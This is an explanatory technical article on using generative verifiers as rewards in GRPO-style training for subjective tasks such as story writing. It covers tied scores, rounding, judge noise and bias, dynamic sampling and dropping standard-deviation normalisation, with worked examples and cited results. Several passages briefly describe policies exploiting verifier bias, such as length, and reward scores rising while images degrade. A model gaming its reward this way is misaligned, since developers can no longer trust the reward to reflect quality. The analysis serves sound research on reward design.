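# Generative verifiers as reward models for subjective tasks: how fine and how reliable their judgements must be

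## What is a generative verifier, and how does its judgement train a model?

A generative verifier is a language model that judges a response by writing text about it. It reads the prompt and the response, usually writes out some reasoning, and ends with a verdict that a program can turn into a number. Developers can use the number to pick the best of several finished answers, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is the quantity a second model learns to increase. The second use matters most for tasks such as writing short stories, where no program can check the answer but a language model can read the story and give it a mark out of ten.

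A sensible mark can still be a poor reward. If a teacher gives each of four essays 7 out of 10, the marks may be fair, but the writer can't tell from them which essay to imitate.

### The training loop

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), drawing each token at random from a set of probabilities. Training changes those probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies an example response, and the training algorithm makes each of its tokens more probable. Reinforcement fine-tuning has no example to copy. It runs as a loop:

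1. The training program takes a prompt from a dataset.
2. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several responses to that prompt. They differ because of the random draws.
3. A rule or another model gives each response a reward.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses with high rewards become more probable and those with low rewards less so.

The cycle then repeats with the next prompt. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* calls it "sample, grade, update". The policy can only learn from responses that it already writes occasionally, which is why OpenAI warns that this method will not improve a model with a 0% success rate on a task. Everything the policy learns about quality has to come through step 3.

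OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning as a product in December 2024, through a research programme for tasks it called verifiable, meaning that a grader can easily mark an answer against a "correct" one. The next year, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* announced that verified organisations could use the method on o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Each customer defined a grader. The options in OpenAI's *Graders* range from a string check, which returns 1 or 0, to a "score model", which is a generative verifier. A score model is a separate language model that returns a number along with a list of reasoning steps.

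OpenAI is closing the product. It stopped taking new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing ones from 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model that the guide lists for the method. Microsoft was still extending its own version in April, when it added three GPT-4.1 models as graders (Microsoft, 2026). The loop is not proprietary, and researchers run it on their own models.

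OpenAI's advice on when to use reinforcement fine-tuning would rule out most of the tasks for which people want generative verifiers. *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* calls a task "too fuzzy" if two careful people often disagree on the solution, and recommends rewriting or splitting the task until experts agree. This is good advice for a tax question, but rewriting a short story task until experts agreed would probably turn it into a different task. The advice is also slightly at odds with the guide's own list of objectives, which includes style.

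*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes using the API to train a model to write funny jokes on a given topic, each under 280 characters. A rule can check a joke's length but not whether it is funny. The jokes looked quite different from those in an earlier experiment that the post loosely reproduced, and there is no answer key to show which run went right.

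### Three sources of reward

When a task has an answer key, a rule is enough to set the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of training on checkable answers, uses a typical rule in which the reward is 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Such a reward has only two levels, but the same response always gets the same reward, and the reward is correct when the matching works.

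For tasks without a key, the older solution is a scalar reward model. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they choose, and fit a model that predicts the choices. The model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r$, and writes no text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training objective from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

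$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the response the person chose, and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The probability is 0.5 if the two scores are equal, 0.73 if the chosen response scores one point higher, and 0.88 if it scores two points higher. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, which is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

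The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 3.2 from such a model means nothing without another score to compare it with. If people prefer one story to another 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 0.4; if they prefer it 95% of the time, the gap is about 2.9. A small gap can therefore mean either that everyone is unsure about the pair, or that a solid majority loves one story and a solid minority loves the other.

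Generative verifiers replace the extra layer with the model's ordinary output. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, gave the design its standard form. They showed a language model a problem and a proposed solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and trained it to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. For the score they ignored which word the model would print and took the probability that it assigned to "Yes":

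$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

where $I$ is the question and $\theta$ stands for the verifier's parameters. A printed verdict has two levels. The probability behind it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

In the second version, the verifier first writes a critique that goes through the solution step by step, and the score is the probability of "Yes" after that critique. Because a critique can contain mistakes, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 critiques of each solution and averaged the 32 probabilities. In one example, a word problem involves two streaming services that cost \$10 each, and the proposed solution charges for only one of them. A conventional verifier, which outputs a number without writing anything, gave this wrong solution 0.999, while the critique-writing verifier gave it 0.0015. On a harder problem, where the solution contained an algebra slip, the conventional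 score was 0.827 and the averaged score was 0.438, which is below 0.5 but not a confident rejection.

Zhang and colleagues tested the verifiers by having them choose the best of several solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the critique-writing verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%, and on two string-manipulation tasks from 5% to 45.3%. These results are strong, but training a model on subjective tasks is different. Choosing a winner requires only that a good response score highest, whereas training uses the whole set of scores. The tasks also had right answers, and the method used correctness labels both as the "Yes" and "No" targets and to filter the machine-written critiques from which the verifier learned. A verifier for short stories has to get its standard from human preferences or from instructions in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues found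 that a model working from a prompt alone usually did worse than a trained verifier on reasoning tasks. The score can also mean something different on a subjective task. For a sum, a "Yes" probability of 0.44 expresses doubt about whether the answer is correct. If the question is whether a poem is good, the same score could express doubt or mean that the poem is middling.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extended the idea from selection to training, using the verifier's confidence as the reward across a range of domains, though its verifiers still compared each response with a reference answer. Most judges of open-ended work write a critique and then give a verdict, and the form of the verdict varies. In one reward from *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the judge can only rate a revision as better than the original (1), about equal (0.5) or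 worse (0). The judges in *EnGRICH* (2026) write a critique of two responses and choose A or B. OpenAI's score model returns a decimal number, and the documented format puts the number before the reasoning steps. A model that fills in the fields in that order, with no thinking beforehand, produces its score before any explanation.

Writing critiques takes computation. If a developer sampled 64 responses to a prompt, as one well-known maths run did, and wanted 32 critiques of each response, the verifier would have to write 2,048 critiques before the policy could learn anything from that prompt.

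### From scores to advantages

That maths run comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind much of the research on generative verifiers as rewards. (In the same paper "RFT" stands for rejection sampling fine-tuning, a different method that keeps the correct responses and trains on them as ordinary examples.) An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the policy can tell a good result from a merely usual one. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. For response $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

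$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the $G$ responses in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one makes it less so, and the size sets how hard the algorithm pushes. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a fine sentence in a poor story goes down with the rest of it. Two restraints keep the steps small. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. Neither one has any information about quality.

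Suppose a verifier gives four stories 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7, so the deviations are −1, 0, 0 and +1. Their squares add up to 2; dividing by four gives 0.5, and the square root of that is about 0.71. Dividing the deviations by 0.71 gives the advantages:

| Story | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Second | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 8 | +1 | +1.41 |

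This calculation follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squares by the group size. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which makes the advantages of the first and fourth stories ±1.22. The update makes the policy more likely to write the fourth story and less likely to write the first. The other two stories contribute nothing to the reward part of the update, even though 7 out of 10 is a good score.

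The scores 1, 2, 2 and 3 would have produced the same advantages, as would 60, 70, 70 and 80. Adding a constant to every reward in the group shifts the mean by the same amount, and multiplying every reward by a positive number scales the standard deviation by the same factor. A harsh verifier and a lenient one therefore train the policy identically if the gaps between their scores are in the same proportions. Even 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1 give −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, which is a concern because a difference of a tenth of a point may well be due to chance.

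This arithmetic requires the marks to differ, which has little to do with whether they are fair. Had all four stories scored 7, every advantage would have been zero. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that, because GRPO normalises within the group, rewards should vary whenever the responses differ in quality, and should keep partial credit instead of reducing it to pass or fail.

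### What a score contains

A subjective task has no answer key, and informed people can disagree about which response is better. Fiction, open-ended conversation, much expert advice and most image generation are examples. The boundary is not sharp, and a single response can have both objective and subjective parts. A medical answer may state a dose, which is right or wrong, in a tone that one patient finds kind and another finds evasive.

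Granularity is the number of levels of quality that a reward actually distinguishes among responses to the same prompt. In the group above it is three, however many levels the official scale has. For example, the sample grading prompt in OpenAI's guide asks for any number from 0 to 1, but it describes only five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), and every worked example is scored at one of these. A verifier that follows the examples uses at most five levels, and it may well use only one or two of them for four decent responses to the same question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the word differently, to mean how finely the criteria are divided, from one overall judgement to a list of yes-or-no items.

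A verifier's reliability is how closely its judgements agree with each other when repeated, and with the intended standard. Either kind of agreement can exist without the other. For example, a verifier that always prefers the longer response will be consistent, but wrong in the same way each time. OpenAI advises developers testing a judge to check both that its grades are stable and that they match preference. The guide to graders also describes a simple test, in which the grader scores three answers that experts have already ranked and developers check whether the scores give the same order.

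A short formula holds these ideas together. For response $i$,

$$s_i = R(q_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the score that training receives and $q_i$ is the true quality of the response. The bias $b_i$ is error that recurs whenever a response has a certain feature, such as length. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ is error that changes from one judgement to the next. $R$ rounds the result to the nearest level on the scale.

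Rounding alone can distort the training signal considerably. Suppose the true qualities of the four stories are 6.2, 6.6, 7.4 and 7.8. On a whole-number scale, an otherwise perfect verifier gives them 6, 7, 7 and 8, the same scores as before. Without rounding, the advantages would have been −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. With rounding, the second and third stories both get an advantage of zero, so training neither discourages the second nor encourages the third.

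If the verifier now gives long stories an extra point, and only the second story is long, that story's score rises from 6.6 to 7.6 and rounds to 8. The scores are then 6, 8, 7 and 8, and the advantages are −1.51, +0.90, −0.30 and +0.90. The policy learns to write more like the second story, which is worse than average, and less like the third, which is better. If all four stories had been long, the extra point would have left the advantages unchanged, so bias hurts training to the extent that it differs between stories in the same group.

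Noise does not cancel in that way, because each response gets its own random error. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, then before any rounding the verifier would put the second and third stories in the wrong order about one time in eight, although their true qualities are 0.8 apart. Averaging four independent judgements of each story halves the noise and cuts the reversals to roughly one in 85, but averaging any number of judgements would not remove the point for length.

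The term $q_i$ is the hardest to defend. On a subjective task, two good readers may rank the same stories in opposite orders, so there may not be any true quality for the verifier to miss. The formula can still be used if a developer decides whose judgement $q_i$ represents, perhaps the average reader's or a particular editor's, and measures the verifier's error against that judgement.

Each remaining question mainly concerns one of these terms. Tied scores come from $R$, and finer scoring is an attempt to undo it. Noise makes very small gaps risky to train on, and is one reason to ask for comparisons or separate criteria instead of a single mark. A policy that learns to exploit its verifier gains reward from $b$. Assessing a verifier when people disagree requires first deciding what $q$ is.

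## Why do tied scores stop learning?

When every response in a group gets the same reward, as when all four stories scored 7, every advantage is zero. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so training software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The policy learns nothing about quality from such a group, which is called a zero-variance group, or a tied group for short. If the run also penalises drift from the reference copy, that penalty still applies, so a tied group can move the policy back towards its starting point.

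Generating and judging the responses in a tied group still takes compute, so the more often groups tie, the more compute is wasted.

### The chance of a tie

Take a pass/fail reward, and suppose that each response to a certain prompt passes with probability $p$. The $G$ responses in the group are independent draws from the same policy, so they all pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a tie is the sum:

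$$P(\text{tie}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work this out for a prompt on which the policy succeeds one time in ten, with eight responses per group. The chance that all eight succeed is negligible and the chance that all eight fail is $0.9^8$, or 0.43, so the policy learns nothing from 43% of the groups for that prompt. Sixteen responses per group would reduce the figure to 19%, but with twice the sampling. If the policy succeeds only one time in a hundred, groups of eight tie 92% of the time and even groups of 64 tie 53% of the time. The formula is symmetrical, so the policy learns as little from a prompt it nearly always gets right as from one it nearly always gets wrong.

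A scale with more levels works the same way. If $p_k$ is the probability that a response receives level $k$, then all $G$ responses receive that level with probability $p_k^G$, and

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_k p_k^G$$

A verifier that used all ten levels of a 1–10 scale equally often would give all eight responses in a group the same score about once in ten million groups. If it instead gives 8 nine times in ten and divides the rest equally between 7 and 9, the probability of a tie is $0.9^8 + 2 \times 0.05^8$, or about 0.43. This is as high as for the pass/fail reward above, because the verifier never uses the other seven levels. The tie rate depends almost entirely on how often the verifier gives its most common score. If it gave 8 only seven times in ten, about 6% of groups would tie, however it distributed the other scores.

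Real judges bunch their scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. On a 1–10 scale, the preferred responses often scored above 8, but two judges also gave the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Ties were frequent. On a 1–5 scale, one judge scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of cases and another in only 16.9%.

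When a verifier gives every response in a group the same score, adding a second reward doesn't make that score contribute to learning. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score with the success of a program. A tied judge score only shifts or scales all the other rewards by the same amount, which leaves the advantages unchanged, so the program's success alone determines how the responses are ranked.

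A group can be nearly useless even when its scores aren't all the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore count tied pairs as well as tied groups in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. In one example, six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The group isn't tied, but 15 of its 28 pairs are, and the policy can't learn which of the top six is best. With the verifier that gives 8 nine times in ten, about two-thirds of the groups that aren't tied would consist of seven 8s and one other score.

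### Ties in real training runs

The best counts of tied groups come from mathematics, where a program checks each answer and the reward is pass/fail. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, define the advantage collapse rate as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, typically one millionth. They trained six models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, using groups of eight answers. The rate averaged 28% for the largest model and 45% for the smallest, even though they had picked problems of intermediate difficulty, where ties should be rarest. For one model, every answer was wrong in 24.8% of groups and right in 15.2%.

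He and colleagues also trained 245 configurations with different model sizes, problem difficulties and group sizes, and compared the collapse rate over the first 100 steps with the final accuracy. The line that fitted best was

$$\text{final accuracy (\%)} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{collapse rate}$$

so a run with ten percentage points more ties finished about three points lower. The early rate accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. I would not read this as the damage done by ties, because a small model on hard problems would have both more ties and lower accuracy even if ties were harmless.

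Their remedy is better evidence because it changes the ties while keeping the model and the problems the same. It includes invented rewards when calculating a tied group's mean and standard deviation. Eight wrong answers then score below the average, so training makes them less likely, while eight right answers score above it and become more likely. For a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, this raised accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 58.6% with ordinary GRPO to 67.2%. However, ordinary GRPO training lowered the scores of all six models on GSM8K, the grade-school maths set, and the largest model fell from 89.2% to 71.8%, so something besides ties was probably going wrong in those runs.

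The remedy would be hard to transfer to short stories. It works because a 0 is known to be bad and a 1 is known to be good, but when four stories tie at 7 out of 10, it isn't obvious whether training should make them more or less likely. The collapse rate is also less informative for stories. It is a measure that He and colleagues recommend for pass/fail rewards with deterministic verifiers, which always give the same response the same verdict. With a noisy verifier, random errors can break ties and make the rate look healthy.

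Ties can be far more common than the average pass rate suggests. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 Python programming tasks, with four responses per group. Overall, 83% of the responses received no reward. If every task had been equally hard throughout training, the formula would predict ties in 48% of groups, but 74% tied. This is probably because the model hardly ever solves some tasks and nearly always solves others, and groups for those tasks tie much more often than groups for tasks it solves about half the time.

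Ties were less of a problem for open-ended tasks in a study by Zhang, Li and colleagues. They trained two small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge that gave a true-or-false verdict on each of several weighted criteria. Only 2.6% to 8.4% of groups tied, because a weighted sum of several verdicts can take many values, but 26% to 38% of pairs still tied.

One comparison fits poorly with the view that ties determine the outcome. In a medical run where the judge wrote a critique before each verdict, 6.2% of groups tied over the first 80 steps. When the same judge gave verdicts without critiques, 38.8% tied. Yet the trained models scored about the same, with 0.261 and 0.262 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and 0.321 and 0.323 on a second medical test. Perhaps the 61% of groups that didn't tie were enough for a model of that size, or perhaps something else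 limited both runs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced the true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, which reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings they tried. The resulting models scored higher in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger of two judges, but in only three of eight with the weaker one. Fewer ties therefore seem to help mainly when the judge can use the extra levels well.

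### Fewer ties without better results

Bansal and colleagues tested the same idea more directly on a search task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to rewrite questions as search queries, which a fixed search system then looked up. They used about 79,000 questions for training and 9,000 for testing, all from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers.

They compared four kinds of reward:

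- The binary reward is 1 if the search finds the answer within a set number of results, and 0 otherwise.
- The stepped reward, which they took from an earlier system called DeepRetrieval, has a few levels that correspond to bands of search performance.
- The dense retrieval reward depends on how many of the retrieved passages contain the answer and how high they rank. Two multipliers reduce it if the query drops important words from the question or is badly formed.
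- The last reward mixes the dense one with marks from a language model, which scores the query on four criteria drawn from experts' explanations. These marks receive a weight of 15%, 30% or 45%.

Before training, the team sampled eight rewrites of each question from the model, ran each search once and applied every reward to the same results, so any differences in the number of ties must come from the rewards. In the table below, a usable group is one whose rewards are not all equal, and recall is the percentage of test questions for which the search returned the answer document in the top three or top ten results.

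| Method | Usable groups | Recall, top 3 | Recall, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question left unchanged | – | 71.91 | 83.32 |
| Rewrite by prompting, no training | – | 67.90 | 80.60 |
| Binary reward | 6.5% | 67.96 | 80.82 |
| Stepped reward | 17.5% | 68.54 | 80.95 |
| Dense retrieval reward | 41.4% | 71.94 | 81.96 |
| Dense reward, 15% expert criteria | 44.6% | 74.00 | 83.94 |
| Dense reward, 30% expert criteria | 43.9% | 73.62 | 83.91 |
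| Dense reward, 45% expert criteria | 44.1% | 73.92 | 83.93 |

Under the binary reward, 93.5% of groups tied. Easy prompts seem to have caused most of these ties, although Bansal and colleagues illustrate the problem with hard ones. They report that all eight rewrites failed in 18.34% of groups. If that count comes from the same sample, all eight succeeded in roughly 75% of groups. This is plausible, since the unchanged question already finds the answer document in the top ten 83% of the time.

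The dense reward made more than six times as many groups usable, but 59% of groups still tied. Part of the reason is that the reward multiplies its components, so if none of the eight queries retrieves a passage with the answer, they all score zero, however close some of them came. The policy may also produce the same query eight times, and any reward that depends only on the query gives identical queries the same score.

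The recall results are less encouraging. Training on the binary reward gave almost the same result as prompting without training, and both had recall in the top three about four points below that of the unchanged question. Although the dense retrieval reward gave the model far more groups to learn from, it only brought recall in the top three back to the level of the unchanged question (71.94 against 71.91), and recall in the top ten was still lower (81.96 against 83.32).

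Adding the expert criteria raised the share of usable groups by only about three percentage points, but recall in the top three rose by about two points and exceeded that of the unchanged question. In the top ten, the advantage over the unchanged question was only 0.6 points. Bansal and colleagues conclude that having a signal is not enough and that what the reward measures determines what the model learns from it. Another test supports this. When they took models trained on the top ten results and tested them on the top three, the model with the plain dense reward fell to 68.98, while the three with expert criteria stayed near 73.6.

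The comparison between the binary and dense rewards does not isolate the effect of the reward. The main text attributes any difference in outcome to the reward, but according to a note in the appendix, the dense runs also replaced tied groups with fresh ones, while the binary run did not. This gave the dense runs an extra source of usable groups, and it is unknown how much of their lead came from it. The comparison between dense rewards with and without expert criteria does not have this problem and matters most here, although each result comes from a single training run.

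The tie counts are sound, but they come from the untrained model, and the proportions could have changed as soon as training began. The experiment also used only one dataset of factual questions, and the retrieval part of the reward uses the known answers. The results are good evidence that removing ties does not guarantee learning, but much weaker evidence of how well a verifier could judge a story.

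### Discarding tied groups

Vanguard's dense runs replace tied groups, a common technique known as dynamic sampling. It comes from *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong on training a model for competition maths. *DAPO* samples 16 responses to each prompt, discards the prompt if all the responses are right or all are wrong, and keeps drawing prompts until it has a full batch of 512. As the policy masters more prompts, fewer in each batch would be useful without this step, which would make the updates noisier.

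The researchers added their changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and brought the largest gain, from 42 to 50 points on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. Some of that gain may depend on the earlier changes.

If a share $t$ of groups tie, dynamic sampling has to generate $1/(1-t)$ groups for every one it keeps. That is 1.7 groups when 40% tie, and about 15 under Vanguard's binary reward. He and colleagues found that dynamic sampling needed 1.8 times as many responses as ordinary GRPO and used 54.4% of them. It raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 65.0% to 68.3%. Dropping the tied groups without sampling replacements reached 67.1%, and the 1.2-point difference between the two methods is within run-to-run variation.

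*DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because a few very long responses dominate generation time and the model needed fewer updates. I doubt that this would carry over fully to a generative verifier. Checking a maths answer takes almost no compute, but a verifier has to read and judge every story in a group before the program can detect a tie.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, found that dynamic sampling held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75, and that it added substantial computation. The paper suggests that filtering may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. But the rule in *DAPO* removes whole groups of responses, so the two papers may not have tested quite the same thing.

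*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects more generally that dynamic sampling discards most hard prompts and most easy ones, and so confines training to a narrow range of middling difficulty. For example, if the policy solves a prompt one time in a hundred, all eight responses in a group fail 92% of the time, and the group is discarded. The paper proposes sampling more responses to hard prompts instead, which makes a rare success more likely to appear.

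Discarding tied groups can lose more on subjective tasks. Discarding eight correct answers to a sum loses little if the developer wants only correctness. But eight short stories that all score 8 may differ a great deal, and drawing another prompt doesn't recover the differences that the verifier missed. The filter also can't distinguish a group with one better story from a group in which one score differs because of random error. If all eight stories were equally good and the verifier randomly gave each one a score other than 8 one time in ten, 57% of the groups would pass the filter, though none would contain a real difference in quality to learn from.

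## Why do small differences in score make training unstable?

A group can pass the filter and still provide no useful training signal. Suppose eight stories are equally good, but the verifier happens to give one of them 8 and the other seven 7. The mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the story that scored 8 gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If four stories had scored 4 and the other four 9, a gap of five points, the advantages would have been only −1 and +1.

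### How the size of a gap disappears

Only the proportions between the gaps count, so the advantages would still be +2.65 and −0.38 if the verifier used decimals and gave the lucky story 7.01 instead of 8. When one response in a group of $G$ scores higher than all the others by some amount $\delta$, and the others tie, its advantage is

$$\frac{\delta\,(G-1)/G}{\delta\,\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

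This is also the largest advantage that any response can get in a group of that size, and it rises to 3.87 in a group of 16. The tiny constant in the denominator does little to limit these advantages. With a constant of 0.0001, a gap of a thousandth of a point would still produce an advantage of +2.03. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference, so the better-scored response gets +1 and the other −1 regardless of the gap.

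One such group does little harm. Any of the eight stories could have received the extra hundredth of a point by chance, so over many groups these pushes tend to cancel, although they make each update more erratic. They would not cancel if the scores were biased towards length. If the longest story got the extra hundredth each time, training would push towards length with the full +2.65.

When scores are whole numbers, two different scores are at least a full point apart, even if the stories differ very little in quality. For example, stories with true qualities of 7.48 and 7.52 are scored 7 and 8. If they are grouped with stories at 6.6 and 8.4, the advantages without rounding would be −1.41, −0.03, +0.03 and +1.41, so the middle two stories would have almost no effect on training. With rounding, the scores are 7, 7, 8 and 8 and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, so training discourages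 the 7.48 story as strongly as the 6.6 one.

A little noise can also change a score that is near a rounding boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.05, the verifier puts the middle two stories in the right order 43% of the time, ties them 45% and reverses them 12%.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also shrink real differences when one score is badly wrong. Suppose eight stories deserve 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The advantages of the best and worst stories then differ by 3.27. If the program fails to read the verdict on one of the 7s and records 0, the standard deviation more than doubles and that difference falls to 1.53. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves more generally that as one score moves further from the rest, the differences between the other advantages shrink towards zero.

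### The illusory advantage

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev and found that reward models often give very similar scores to images made from the same prompt. They also found that dividing by the small standard deviation of these scores turns negligible gaps into large advantages, which they call "illusory advantage".

Their derivation leaves out clipping and the penalty for drift. Write $\Delta r_i$ for image $i$'s reward minus the group mean, and $\sigma_r$ for the group's standard deviation, so that the advantage is $\Delta r_i / \sigma_r$. Since $\sigma_r$ is the same for every image in the group, it comes out of the sum:

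$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\big(\rho_{i,t}(\theta)\,\Delta r_i\big)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the quantity that training increases, $T$ is the number of steps the model takes to make an image, and $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probability of a step under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that took it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the update is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$.

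That conclusion needs correcting, because the $\Delta r_i$ inside the sum shrink along with $\sigma_r$. The squared advantages add up to $G$ in every group that isn't tied, so a group with small score gaps produces an update of about the same size as a group with wide gaps, other things being equal, but on much weaker evidence.

How much weaker depends on the noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each reward as $q_i + \varepsilon_i$, true quality plus noise, which gives

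$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \text{Var}(q) + \tau^2$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of half a point. If the true qualities in a group have a standard deviation of one point, noise accounts for 20% of the variance in the scores. If they have a standard deviation of a tenth of a point, it accounts for 96%. GRPO gives the two groups equal weight. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound: for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in the normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

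Wang and colleagues trained on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt, and the images visibly deteriorated even as the reward scores rose. With a reward model called HPSv2, the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, they drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores and its images deteriorated sooner, which fits the explanation, though two reward models can differ in many other ways.

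The decline is less clear in the scores than in the images. Three automatic measures of image quality that were not used in training rose in both runs. On one of them, ImageReward, the original model scored 1.27, the HPSv2 run 1.34 and the UnifiedReward run 1.38. Perhaps those measures also give higher scores to dark or saturated images, or perhaps the scores were taken before the worst of the decline. On a test of how well the images matched their prompts, the score fell from 61.3 to 58.8 in the HPSv2 run and rose to 63.6 in the UnifiedReward run.

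The dark images also suggest bias more than noise. Random errors would not push every run with UnifiedReward towards the same style, so the reward model must have scored darker images higher to begin with, and the division could only have amplified that bias. Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates from comparisons between images, but did not report a run that kept the scores and left out the division.

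### Leaving out the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean score without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant of GRPO, makes this change among others, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains.

| Scores in the group | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 7s and one 8 | −0.38 and +2.65 | −0.125 and +0.875 |
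| Seven 7s and one 7.01 | −0.38 and +2.65 | −0.00125 and +0.00875 |
| Four 4s and four 9s | −1 and +1 | −2.5 and +2.5 |

Without the division, the chance difference of a hundredth of a point has almost no effect, and the five-point gap counts for much more than the one-point gap. In the earlier example with half a point of noise, the tight group's share of the two groups' combined squared advantages would fall from 50% to 17%. A single misread score would also not change the gaps between the other seven advantages.

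Leaving out the division by the standard deviation helps less when the verifier is coarse. If the verifier gives nearly every story 7 or 8, all the groups that aren't tied have similar standard deviations, so leaving out the division hardly changes their relative weights. In the limiting case of a pass/fail reward, with eight responses per group, the standard deviation of an untied group lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can change the relative size of advantages by a factor of at most 1.51. *What Broke & Why* (2026) objects even to this, because it gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always passes or fails. But the much larger distortions require small gaps between rewards, so a finer score can reduce ties and make this problem worse.

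Leaving out the division also makes the scale matter. A verifier that marks out of 100 would now push ten times as hard as one that marks out of 10, and a rescaled reward can look like a better algorithm. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when one of eight responses passes, leaving out the division makes the advantages almost three times smaller. A run that becomes stable without the division may therefore have become stable because it takes smaller steps. (Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales its updates and would undo part of this, but the reward would still count for less against the penalty for drift.)

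The most relevant evidence for the remedy comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using eight responses per prompt. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4o and the number of distinct answers the model gave on a test of variety.

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general instructions (%) | 48.7 | 52.6 |
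| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing (%) | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| NoveltyBench, distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 |

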